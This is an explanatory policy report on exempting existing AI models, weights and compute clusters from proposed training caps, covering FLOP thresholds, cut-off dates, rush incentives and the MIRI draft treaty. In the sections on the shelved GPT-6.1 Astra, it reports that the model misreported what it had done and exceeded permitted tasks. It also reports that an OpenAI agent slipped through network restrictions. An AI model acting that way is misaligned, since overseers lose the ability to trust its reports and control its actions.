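# Grandfathering Existing AI Models and Computing Clusters Under New Licensing Regimes

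## What grandfathering means for models, weights and computing clusters

Grandfathering means exempting what already exists from all or part of a new rule. Governments do this routinely. When a state tightens the emission standard for power stations, for example, it often applies the new standard only to new stations. A government that capped or licensed the training of the most powerful AI models would face the same choice. When the rule took effect, companies and states would already hold models that the rule would have forbidden, along with the chips used to train them. The government would have to decide whether the owners could keep using these models and chips, and on what terms.

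Exempting existing models and clusters may reward the developers who hurried to build before the rule came in, and may leave them with so much capability that the cap achieves little. Refusing the exemption takes away services that people rely on and gives the states that lead in AI a reason not to join.

### How developers make and run a model

A current AI model consists mostly of its weights, hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In training, software passes enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Developers then continue with post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which software shifts the weights towards outputs that score well. The resulting weights are stored as a file. Running the model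 to answer a question or write a program is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the computation a task uses to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second, which measures how fast the chips work, corresponds to the car's speed. A slow group of chips can perform as much computation as a fast one if it runs for longer, so drafters of AI treaties tend to limit the number of chips in one place as well as total computation.

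A computing cluster is a group of AI chips with fast connections between them, so that thousands of chips can share one training run. Chips differ in speed, so drafters convert them into H100-equivalents, one unit being the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) puts the price of sixteen H100s in 2025 at about $500,000. The institute argues for a long halt to the race towards AI that far surpasses humans. One H100 can perform about 2×10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. At half that speed, sixteen would need about a week for 10^22 FLOP, nearly two years for 10^24 and about 96 years for 5×10^25. A cluster of 10,000 H100s at the same speed would perform 5×10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks, if the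 work divided among the chips without loss.

### Sorting activities by computation

A regulator can measure the computation used to train a model but cannot know in advance what the model will be able to do. Training always requires computation, developers can estimate the amount before a run begins, and inspectors can check it afterwards. Pistillo and colleagues point out that large runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

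A tiered licensing scheme sorts training runs by how much compute they use. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval and the authorities monitor the run. The draft bans training above a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

Drafters disagree widely about where to set compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight international proposals, of which only four name a threshold, and the caps in those four range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP would be far above the cap in the strictest proposal. In the two most permissive, listed as Miotti and Aguirre, the same model would fall in the middle band, where a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring. The number of existing models that would need grandfathering therefore depends first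 on the cap, and a high cap leaves few.

Computation is also only a rough proxy for harm, and a threshold based on it can become outdated. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore treat a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a cap of 10^25. They expect better training methods to make any fixed cap outdated and want an expert panel to revise it regularly. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

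If algorithms kept improving at this rate, then in about three and a half years a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match an exempt one trained with 5×10^25, and the exemption would lose its value. But the same draft also restricts research into better algorithms to stop this trend. If that worked, the exempt model would keep its lead for as long as the agreement lasted.

### What a ban on new training leaves behind

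A cap on training does not by itself forbid anyone to run models that have already been trained. Scher and colleagues note that many near-frontier models of 2025 were trained with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP. They give about 4×10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and about 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The draft deliberately allows such models to keep running, to preserve the use of current AI while stopping further advances.

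That leniency depends on a judgement about how dangerous the old models are. *The Closing Window* (2026), which analyses a similar regime, would permit inference on existing systems because they are not catastrophically dangerous. If someone had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to monitor inference and find even the small clusters capable of running the model. According to the paper, containment might then be prohibitively difficult.

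The case for exempting existing models weakens the later a licensing regime begins. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models, wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for "substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This warning is about future models and is not a finding against present ones, but a regime that starts in 2029 would have to decide whether to exempt the models of 2028, which may include such systems.

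Existing chips also remain after new rules take effect. Scher and colleagues argue against monitoring only new production, even though new chips will soon make up most of the world's computing power. They reason that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. A hidden cluster large enough for a banned training run is just as useful to its owner if the rest of the world has ten times more chips.

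### The service, the file and the cluster

"Existing model" can refer to a service, a file or, loosely, the whole installation that runs the model, and a regime can treat these differently. The service is the chatbot that customers use, or the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the developer's machines. The developer can switch the service off quickly, and a regulator knows whom to ask to do so.

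The weights are harder to govern because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or train it further. DeepSeek and OpenAI released the weights of R1 and gpt-oss-120B for public download, so no order to either company could now recover every copy. If a developer has kept a model's weights on its own servers and nobody has stolen them, an order might still work.

Computing clusters are expensive and physical, which makes them far easier to find than a file of model weights. They are hard to grandfather because chips that serve an exempt model today can train a forbidden one tomorrow. The monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose therefore starts with distinguishing inference on old models from training of new ones. They would give inspectors physical access until tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do part of the monitoring, and they would ban any concentration of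 more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

### Four treatments

A licensing regime can treat a model that predates it in four broad ways. Full exemption leaves the model outside the new rule. A deployment-only permit lets the owner keep running the model but not train it. Retroactive licensing requires a licence for the model, and decommissioning permanently withdraws it. Actual drafts combine these treatments and would probably differ most on copying and selling, so the table gives the typical form of each.

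| Treatment | Run | Copy the weights | Sell | Train further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Yes | Yes | Yes, both access and weights | Yes, until the changes make it count as a new model |
| Deployment-only permit | Yes | Only to sites that the permit covers | Access, but not weights | No |
| Retroactive licensing | Yes, if the regulator grants the licence | On the licence's terms | On the licence's terms | Only if the licence says so |
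| Decommissioning | No | No, and the owner deletes existing copies | No | No |

The same treatments apply to clusters with small changes. A fully exempt cluster may do any lawful work without inspection, while a deployment-only cluster may run models but not train them. Under retroactive licensing, the owner registers the chips and accepts conditions on their use. Decommissioning means destroying the chips or shutting them down in a way that others can verify.

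Suppose a company finishes training a model, Heron, a few months before a cap of 10^24 FLOP takes effect. Training Heron took 5×10^25 FLOP, fifty times the cap.

With a full exemption, the company carries on much as before, selling subscriptions, licensing the weights to a partner abroad and doing more post-training on Heron. A rival that had planned an equal model for the following month is not allowed to train it and is limited to a fiftieth of the computation. Heron is now worth more because the cap has removed its future competitors, which makes this the clearest case of a rule rewarding those who raced to train before it took effect.

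A deployment-only permit lets the company keep selling subscriptions to Heron but not change the model's weights. The company can no longer train Heron on events after its original training or improve its programming skills. It also cannot retrain the model to fix a safety gap that users have found, unless the permit makes an exception. It can still improve the software around Heron, such as search tools and memory, because this does not alter the weights.

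If the regime chooses retroactive licensing, it cannot use the cap as the test, because Heron exceeds the cap by a factor of fifty and the company cannot reduce computation it has already used. The regulator must instead assess what Heron can do, who uses it, and how well the company guards the weights. The threshold then triggers scrutiny, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend. The regulator therefore needs expertise in judging models, which a simple cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

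To decommission Heron, the company closes the service, deletes the weights and shows inspectors that it has done so. If it keeps its training data, its code and a cluster of 10,000 H100s, it could make Heron again in about eight weeks. That is its breakout time, the time a party needs to reach what the agreement forbids once it decides to break it. Deleting Heron would therefore achieve very little if the cluster went unmonitored. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states also decommissioned the existing chips and the factories that make them. They nevertheless leave the chips in place, as a compromise between safety and political viability, and rely on inspection and enforcement to catch a violator in time.

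### Where international regimes stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement caps or licenses AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey from April, finds that the international proposals are still conceptual or in early negotiation, and that all of them depend on technology that is not yet good enough, such as meters on the chips. Some domestic laws, mainly the EU's AI Act, do set compute thresholds, but these trigger duties such as evaluation and reporting and do not forbid training.

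The most relevant talks are between the United States and China. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House named the November talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. President Trump told reporters at the time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

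Accounts differ on when the dialogue began. China's commerce ministry said a first session had already taken place as part of the September trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a newly launched dialogue in November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

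The only substantive result on AI that Bessent reported from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Neither government has explained how this would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement does not cover training, existing models or clusters. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

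Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency after Miami, has the most ambitious plan under discussion. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. These include no training cap or licence, so for now the question of what to exempt does not arise. The target is the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, describes two stages: technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves, then a formal global agreement, which would probably meet resistance from Washington, Beijing or both.

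## Choosing the cut-off date and preventing a rush to beat it

To exempt "existing" models, a regulator must choose a qualifying event and a deadline for it. A treaty could, for example, exempt every model whose training finished before the day of signature. If developers can qualify by working faster, they have a reason to rush, so the wording of the exemption affects how many models qualify and how carefully developers make them.

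### The event that makes a model "existing"

The earliest event a rule could use is the start of training. This protects a company that has already committed money to a run, but it is easy to exploit. Just before the deadline, a company could start twenty runs, pause each after ten minutes, and finish them over the next two years as "existing" models.

Using the end of training as the cut-off avoids that trick, but developers decide when training ends. The main run has a planned length, while post-training often goes on for months and can resume after release. If the rule refers only to the main run, a company can do most of the remaining work after the deadline. If it refers to all training, few commercial models would ever count as finished.

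A rule could instead protect the weights that a developer has saved by the deadline. Training software regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a run can resume after a hardware failure. The rule would exempt the checkpoint as it stood on the deadline and treat any further training as new. To show later which file it held, the developer could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint with the regulator. This short code is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters it, so the regulator would not need to see the weights.

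Public release is the easiest event to prove, and the EU's AI Act uses something close to it, the day a developer places a model on the European market. But a release test penalises developers who delay release for more safety testing. It also misses models that a company uses only internally. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's published safety tests, the company used GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest flagship, for its own work under controls similar to those on outside use. The same tests put the model at OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement, meaning roughly that it can speed up AI research considerably. A developer could profit from such a model for a long time without selling access.

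The choice of event decides what happens in some awkward cases, as this table sets out.

| Event before the deadline | Run paused halfway | Finished model, never released | Base model kept for later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training begun | Exempt, and the developer may finish it | Exempt | Exempt, perhaps along with models built on it |
| Training finished | Not exempt | Exempt | Depends on whether the main run alone counts |
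| Weights saved | The checkpoint is exempt, the rest of the run is not | Exempt | Exempt as saved, but later versions are not |
| Released to the public | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |

Suppose the deadline falls four weeks into the training of Heron, the imaginary model that needs eight weeks and 5×10^25 FLOP. If only finished models are exempt, the company gets no exemption, and it would have paid a great deal to finish four weeks sooner. If saved weights are exempt, the company keeps a checkpoint trained with 2.5×10^25 FLOP, which would probably work but less well than the full model. Each extra day of training before the deadline then adds only a little to what the company keeps, so it has less reason to cut corners than under a rule where one day can decide whether the whole model is exempt.

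A training run can be paused partway through. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in September 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped the affected training run and temporarily halted similar work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by mid-November the company had resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting their access to the internet. If a treaty had exempted only models finished by the end of October, OpenAI could have lost the exemption for whatever it was training because of the pause. Its managers would have had to weigh that loss against a safety precaution.

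### The shelved model: GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of how the other cases arise. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 inside ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company said on 28 September it had shelved the release because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards. In internal tests, the model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

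OpenAI will use the base model of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for future generations of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. A base model is the model after its main training run, before post-training turns it into a product. OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the problems and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Digital Trends also reports that the company will keep refining the underlying model. Both accounts draw on a single Wall Street Journal report that includes an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The shelving is more certain than these plans because OpenAI announced it.

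Suppose a cap had exempted models that existed on 1 October 2026. If a model had to be released to count as existing, GPT-6.1 Astra would not have been exempt, although its weights were on OpenAI's servers and OpenAI could have used them internally. If saved weights were enough, the shelved model and its base model would both have been exempt, but the reinforcement learning meant to correct the model's deception would have counted as new training. The cap would then have protected the faulty version and hindered its repair, unless the drafters had made an exception for safety work.

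A release test would also have changed OpenAI's decision in September. With a deadline at the end of October, shelving the model would have meant giving up its exemption, perhaps for as long as the cap lasted, so OpenAI would have had a strong reason to release a model it considered unsafe. This is the best argument against using release as the qualifying event, and it applies to every developer still testing a model as the deadline approaches.

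Product names would also not help a regulator separate old models from new ones. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as "our new frontier model". It may have been developed from the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra, in which case most of its training computation could predate 1 October, but Bloomberg did not report whether it was. A state court may soon have to settle a similar question. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked the court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. If the court agreed, it would have to decide whether more reinforcement learning on an old base model counts as training a new one.

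### Announcement, signature, entry into force or a date in the past

Lawyers usually prefer to set the cut-off at the date a rule enters into force, because nobody has a duty to obey it before then. But treaties can take decades to enter into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force thirty years later, because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

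AI developers work much faster than that. OpenAI planned one flagship for October 2026, dropped it, and released another in November. If two years passed between signature and entry into force, many more such models could become exempt, and the later ones would be better because algorithms keep improving.

Signature comes earlier, but developers can still anticipate it because negotiations are rarely secret and summits are scheduled in advance. If Britain's Manchester compact, planned for November 2027, came to include a cap, developers would have had almost a year to prepare, enough time for about six full runs on Heron's cluster.

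A government can also set the cut-off at the day it announces the planned rule. Britain does this with some taxes. When a chancellor announces on Budget day that a loophole will close, the change often applies from that day, although Parliament passes the law months later. Anyone who uses the loophole in between does so at their own risk. Drafters can also choose an earlier date, before anyone expected a rule. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a weapon before 1967.

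Computing clusters need a cut-off date too, which could be based on when the chips are ordered, delivered or first used. The length of notice matters because data centres can now be built quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures that put the quickest build of a frontier data centre at around four months and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale centre at twelve. With less than four months' notice, a developer can only speed up work on the chips it has or can rent. With a year's notice, it can put up a new building, fill it with chips and declare the whole installation as existing.

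### When rushing pays

A simple calculation shows when a developer gains from hurrying. Let *p* be the chance that the regime arrives before the developer's training run would finish at its normal pace. Let *V* be the value of holding an exempt model rather than none, and *C* the extra cost of finishing early, such as renting more chips or taking chips from paying customers. Let *b* be the chance that the regulator sets the cut-off date far enough in the past to exclude the hurried model.

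If the regime does not arrive in time, which has a chance of 1 − *p*, the developer has spent *C* for nothing, because the model would have been exempt anyway. If the regime arrives and the regulator backdates the cut-off, the hurried model gets no exemption and the developer has again wasted *C*. Hurrying gains *V* only if the regime arrives and the regulator does not backdate, which has a chance of *p*(1 − *b*). A developer interested only in profit therefore rushes if

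*p*(1 − *b*)*V* > *C*.

Rearranging this gives the chance of backdating that is just enough to deter the rush: *b* must exceed 1 − *C*/(*pV*).

Suppose that *p* is 0.3, an exempt model is worth $20 billion and hurrying costs $2 billion. Without backdating, the expected gain is 0.3 × $20 billion, or $6 billion, which is three times the cost. To deter the rush, *b* must exceed 1 − 2/6, or two thirds. The next table keeps the same values for *V* and *C* and changes only *p*, the chance that the regime arrives.

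| Chance that the regime arrives in time (*p*) | Expected gain without backdating | Chance of backdating needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2bn | None |
| 0.3 | $6bn | 67% |
| 0.5 | $10bn | 80% |
| 0.9 | $18bn | 89% |

Deterrence gets harder as the regime becomes more likely, so a vague warning can backfire. Suppose a government hints that a cap is coming and that it may not exempt recent models. If developers respond by raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.6 and *b* from zero to 0.4, the expected gain from rushing rises from $6 billion to $7.2 billion. A warning helps only if developers believe the threat to backdate at least as much as they believe the regime is coming.

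The government can also reduce *V*, for example by granting a permit that covers only deployment. If that permit were worth $5 billion, the expected gain at *p* = 0.3 would be $1.5 billion, less than the cost, and no developer would rush even without backdating. *V* also depends on what competitors do. If five companies finish in time, each exempt model is worth less than if it were the only one, which should discourage some of them from rushing. But a company that expects its rivals to rush may do so too, for fear of being the only one without an exempt model.

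The numbers are illustrative, and *C* is the hardest to estimate. A company that already trains as fast as it can to stay ahead of competitors pays almost nothing extra to meet the deadline. The threat of backdating would not slow it down much, though the deadline would not be the main cause of its speed either. *C* also leaves out the harm to other people when a company shortens its safety tests, so a rush that is barely profitable for the developer could still be very bad for everyone else.

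### Evidence from earlier rules

In a 2003 article, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, the economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied landowners in North Carolina. The act forbids damage to the habitat of endangered species, so owners whose old pines attract the red-cockaded woodpecker can lose the right to cut them, a risk they can avoid by cutting the trees young. Using data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots, Lueck and Michael found that owners near known woodpeckers were more likely to cut than owners further away, and cut younger trees. The birds do not settle at random, so forests near them may differ in other ways, but the pattern closely fits the theory that owners cut early to avoid the restrictions.

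A study of land around Tucson, Arizona, by John List, Michael Margolis and Daniel Osgood bears more directly on the problem of announcing rules in advance. The government was drawing up protected habitat for a rare owl, and landowners could see the restrictions coming. The economists found that development sped up just after events likely to alarm the owners, and that overall it happened about a year earlier.

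Taxpayers reacted on a larger scale when the British government announced in April 2009 that a 50% tax rate on income above £150,000 would begin in April 2010. The tax authority later estimated that people had brought forward £16 billion to £18 billion of income to avoid it. Paying a dividend a few months early costs almost nothing, however, so *C* was close to zero in this case. Training a frontier model early takes scarce chips, which would limit how many developers could do it.

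The American machine-gun ban is the closest match for the exemption itself. On 10 April 1986 the House of Representatives added a ban on new civilian machine guns to a firearms bill, and President Reagan signed it on 19 May. Civilians could keep and trade guns that they had lawfully owned before that day. Dealers and makers recall a scramble to register guns in the 39 days in between. The official count can't settle whether they are right, because the roughly 176,000 transferable pre-ban guns that the federal firearms agency counted in 2016 include registrations since 1934. The effect on value is much clearer. A rifle that cost perhaps a thousand dollars in the mid-1980s now sells for tens of thousands, because nobody can add to the supply. A training cap would benefit Heron's owner in the same way.

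Countries have also rushed to beat a cut-off date. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests from 31 October, when talks with the Soviet Union were due to begin. Between 12 September and 30 October the United States set off 37 devices in Nevada. Its laboratories would probably have carried out some of these tests anyway, but not so many in seven weeks. The Soviet Union also tested heavily that October, and twice more in early November, after the talks had opened.

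In July 1974 the same two states agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kilotons, starting on 31 March 1976. They deliberately gave their weapons designers 21 months before the limit took effect. In the last three of those months, the United States carried out seven tests of 200 kilotons or more, according to the Department of Energy's list. France similarly announced a final series of up to eight tests in June 1995, carried out six by January 1996, and signed the comprehensive ban in September 1996.

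None of the test bans exempted an existing stock, but they let each state keep using what it had learned from earlier tests, which had much the same effect. Rushes followed when the actors knew the date well in advance and could act before it easily or with great benefit. Without a large benefit, there may be no rush. The EU gave models released before 2 August 2025 only two extra years to comply, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after that date, so it seems not to have considered the extra time worth hurrying for.

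A fixed-term agreement can also cause a rush when it ends. Finke points out that developers who expect the agreement to lapse can prepare beforehand, for instance by collecting chips and data. The states might then have to restrict preparation too, which is harder to enforce than a limit on training.

### The case against backdating

The main objection to a backdated cut-off is legal: people should be able to know the rules when they act. A company that trained a model lawfully in March should not be held in September to have broken a law that did not exist in March. This objection is decisive against retroactive punishment, and the United States Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. But a backdated cut-off need not punish anyone. It can leave the past training lawful and only deny the model an exemption from rules on its future use, as new product standards do when they apply to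 goods already on sale.

Courts have also accepted limited backdating of civil rules. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the US Supreme Court upheld a December 1987 tax change that Congress had backdated to October 1986. In *Racke* (1979), the European Court of Justice held that a measure may exceptionally take effect before its publication if its purpose demands this and the authorities respect people's legitimate expectations. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not apply retroactively unless the parties make clear that they intend it to.

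Backdating the cut-off to before anyone had heard of the plan would deter nothing, since nobody can respond to a warning they haven't received. It would also hurt developers that may have spent billions on a training run, and hospitals or banks that may have built software on the resulting model. This favours a date no earlier than the first clear public warning. A government could also repay the ordinary cost of a run it refuses to exempt, but not the cost of hurrying or the profit the exemption would have brought. However, if repayment covers everything a developer spends after the warning, the developer risks nothing by carrying on.

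States might refuse to join if the date excluded a model that one of them had just trained. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries kept the same pace, moving the date back by seven months would lower the level of both without changing the gap between them, so neither would have much reason to object on grounds of relative position. But the losses would fall on particular companies and users, who may influence a government more than an average gap does. A country about to finish its first frontier model would resist most. Following the precedent of the French tests, such a country could be allowed to finish a named run and then join, but other members would ask for the same.

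The further back a cut-off date is set, the harder it also becomes to verify which models existed by then. If the regulator announces in advance that it will accept fingerprints of saved weights, developers can deposit them on the cut-off date. For a date two years ago, inspectors would have to rely on the developer's own logs, cloud bills and file records, and a company with billions at stake has a strong incentive to make a file look older than it is.

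The hardest problem is that governments may not keep their word. A government gains by threatening to exclude late models before a rush, but once millions of people use those models, it gains by exempting them. Developers can foresee this, so in the model they will assume a low *b* whatever ministers announce. A government can make the threat more believable by writing the date into the first public draft and requiring developers to tell customers that any model finished after that date may have to shut down. Customers would then be slower to depend on such a model, which would make the exemption easier to refuse.

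## Exempting existing models fully, or only for continued use

Once negotiators agree which models count as existing, they must decide what the owners may do with them. A full exemption leaves a large gap in any training cap, because Heron's owner could use another 5×10^25 FLOP for post-training while a competitor training a new model would have to stop at 10^24 FLOP.

Drafters can keep current AI services running without this gap by allowing continued use but restricting further training. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 sets out this approach in some detail.

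### The rules in the MIRI draft

The draft sets conditions for new training runs in its middle band, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer must first report the run, including all its code and training data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve it in writing, and either side can refuse. The developer may use only training methods on an approved list. Training above 10^24 FLOP is banned, but the agreement's technical body can make exceptions for purposes such as safety evaluations and medical technology if neither country vetoes them.

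The draft agreement defines "post-training" to include any training of a model created before the agreement took effect, and it bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. MIRI's companion post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, confirms that people may keep using these older models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and may post-train them up to the 10^23 limit.

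| Size of a training run (FLOP) | New model | Model from before the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | With approval and monitoring | With approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | With approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

The wider definition has some odd effects. A university that trained a small model with 10^21 FLOP before the agreement could add at most 10^23 FLOP to it in one run, but could train a new model with ten times as much, so it would start again. If the agreement took effect halfway through Heron's training, the remaining 2.5×10^25 FLOP would count as post-training, and a single run could cover only 0.4% of it. Developers would therefore gain little by starting many runs just before the deadline and finishing them afterwards.

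Developers could still gain by rushing to finish a model, because the draft exempts models created before it enters into force and does not define "created". Scher and colleagues also suggest building up to the agreement in stages, beginning with joint declarations and chip tracking, so developers would see the deadline coming well in advance.

The draft restricts the transfer of chips and chipmaking equipment but not of weights, so Heron's owner could sell copies of the file as well as run a service. The exemption depends on membership, however. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large clusters, and help the other members certify that it can no longer train or deploy systems above the thresholds, so it would lose the use of Heron.

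Scher and colleagues allow old models to run partly because they see no practical way to stop it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP in training, and many had openly available weights. People will keep using files they have already downloaded, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications to them. MIRI's *Summary*, an overview from May 2026, counts about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. Both counts leave out models from 2026, so the number that would need an exemption today must be higher.

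This reasoning does not apply to closed models, whose developers keep the weights on their own servers. The case for exempting closed models rests on the benefits of current AI and on diplomacy. Scher and colleagues want countries to see continued, supervised use of their chips as a reason to join.

### What the limit on further training allows

A limit on post-training should leave room for repairs but not for a major upgrade. Repairs such as fixing a safety gap or adding knowledge of recent events usually need little enough computation to fit within such a limit. By a standard estimate, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with a trillion weights, all used for every token, would therefore need about 6×10^21 FLOP to train on a billion tokens, the text of several thousand books. That is below even the 10^22 FLOP at which a developer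 must report a run.

Reinforcement learning can bring much larger gains without much more computation. DeepSeek made R1 from its earlier model V3, mainly through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to hard problems, and R1 became far better at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that the final stage took about 41,000 chip-hours and the whole project, including a preliminary model, about 147,000. The chips were H800s, which do this arithmetic as fast as H100s. If each performed 10^15 FLOP per second, the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, the final stage took about 1.5×10^23 FLOP and the whole project about 5×10^23.

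Chips often run below that speed in reinforcement learning, so the true figures may be lower. The limit of 10^23 would thus have nearly allowed one of the best-known upgrades in the field, and a developer with somewhat better methods might have achieved the same gain without exceeding it.

The limit's effect also depends on whether it applies to each run or to the total. The draft's articles refer to post-training *runs* above 10^23 and include no rule for adding up several runs on the same model. On a literal reading, a company could split R1's final stage into two runs of 7.5×10^22. Inspectors would have to approve both, and they could refuse if they noticed the pattern. MIRI's companion post refers to post-training old models "up to" the limit, which could mean a total, but the articles would be the binding text.

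Inspectors would not see runs below 10^22. An owner could carry out ten runs of just under 10^22, totalling nearly 10^23, without reporting any of them, and a hundred such runs would total nearly 10^24. The draft also obliges governments to prevent activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A government could use this clause against someone who split a large run into small ones, but only if it found out about the splitting.

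The necessary chips would be unmonitored too. The draft allows 16 H100s outside inspected facilities, and by Scher and colleagues' figures these could perform 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. A single unreported run of that size would break the rules, since runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval, but it would be hard to detect. Ten separate week-long runs would do about the same amount of training and would be legal under a literal reading of the draft.

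Limited memory makes it harder to fine-tune the largest models on an unmonitored cluster. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes, and the draft limits an unmonitored cluster's memory as well as its speed. R1's roughly 670 billion weights take up about 670 gigabytes even at one byte each, and training usually needs several times that much memory. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by training only a small set of added weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has less than a fifth as many weights as R1 and would fit far more easily.

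Drafters could close the gap by capping the total post-training done on each model since the agreement began, including small runs. This would work for Heron, because one company holds the weights and keeps logs. It would fail for R1, because thousands of people can train their own copies and nobody could add up all that training. A strict limit would therefore restrict closed models much more than open ones, even though only open models have weights that anybody can misuse.

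### Whether old models are safe to run

The draft assumes that running old models is not dangerous. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough that using them would substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. MIRI also judged that frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". That sense is narrow, because MIRI is mainly concerned with superintelligence and AI that could build it.

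Controlling only training is not enough if an existing model is catastrophically dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues think it would also not be enough if a model could do a substantial part of AI research by itself. In either case, an agreement would have to control inference too. Inspectors can check whether someone is creating a new model much more easily than they can check how people are using an old one.

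Independent testing at the time largely supported the assumption. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and judged it unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by automating AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging its developer.

Even then, the evidence on misuse was less reassuring. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July. MIRI's companion post acknowledges such statements by AI companies. But these safeguards work only while the developer controls the model, and an exemption for downloaded weights has no comparable protection.

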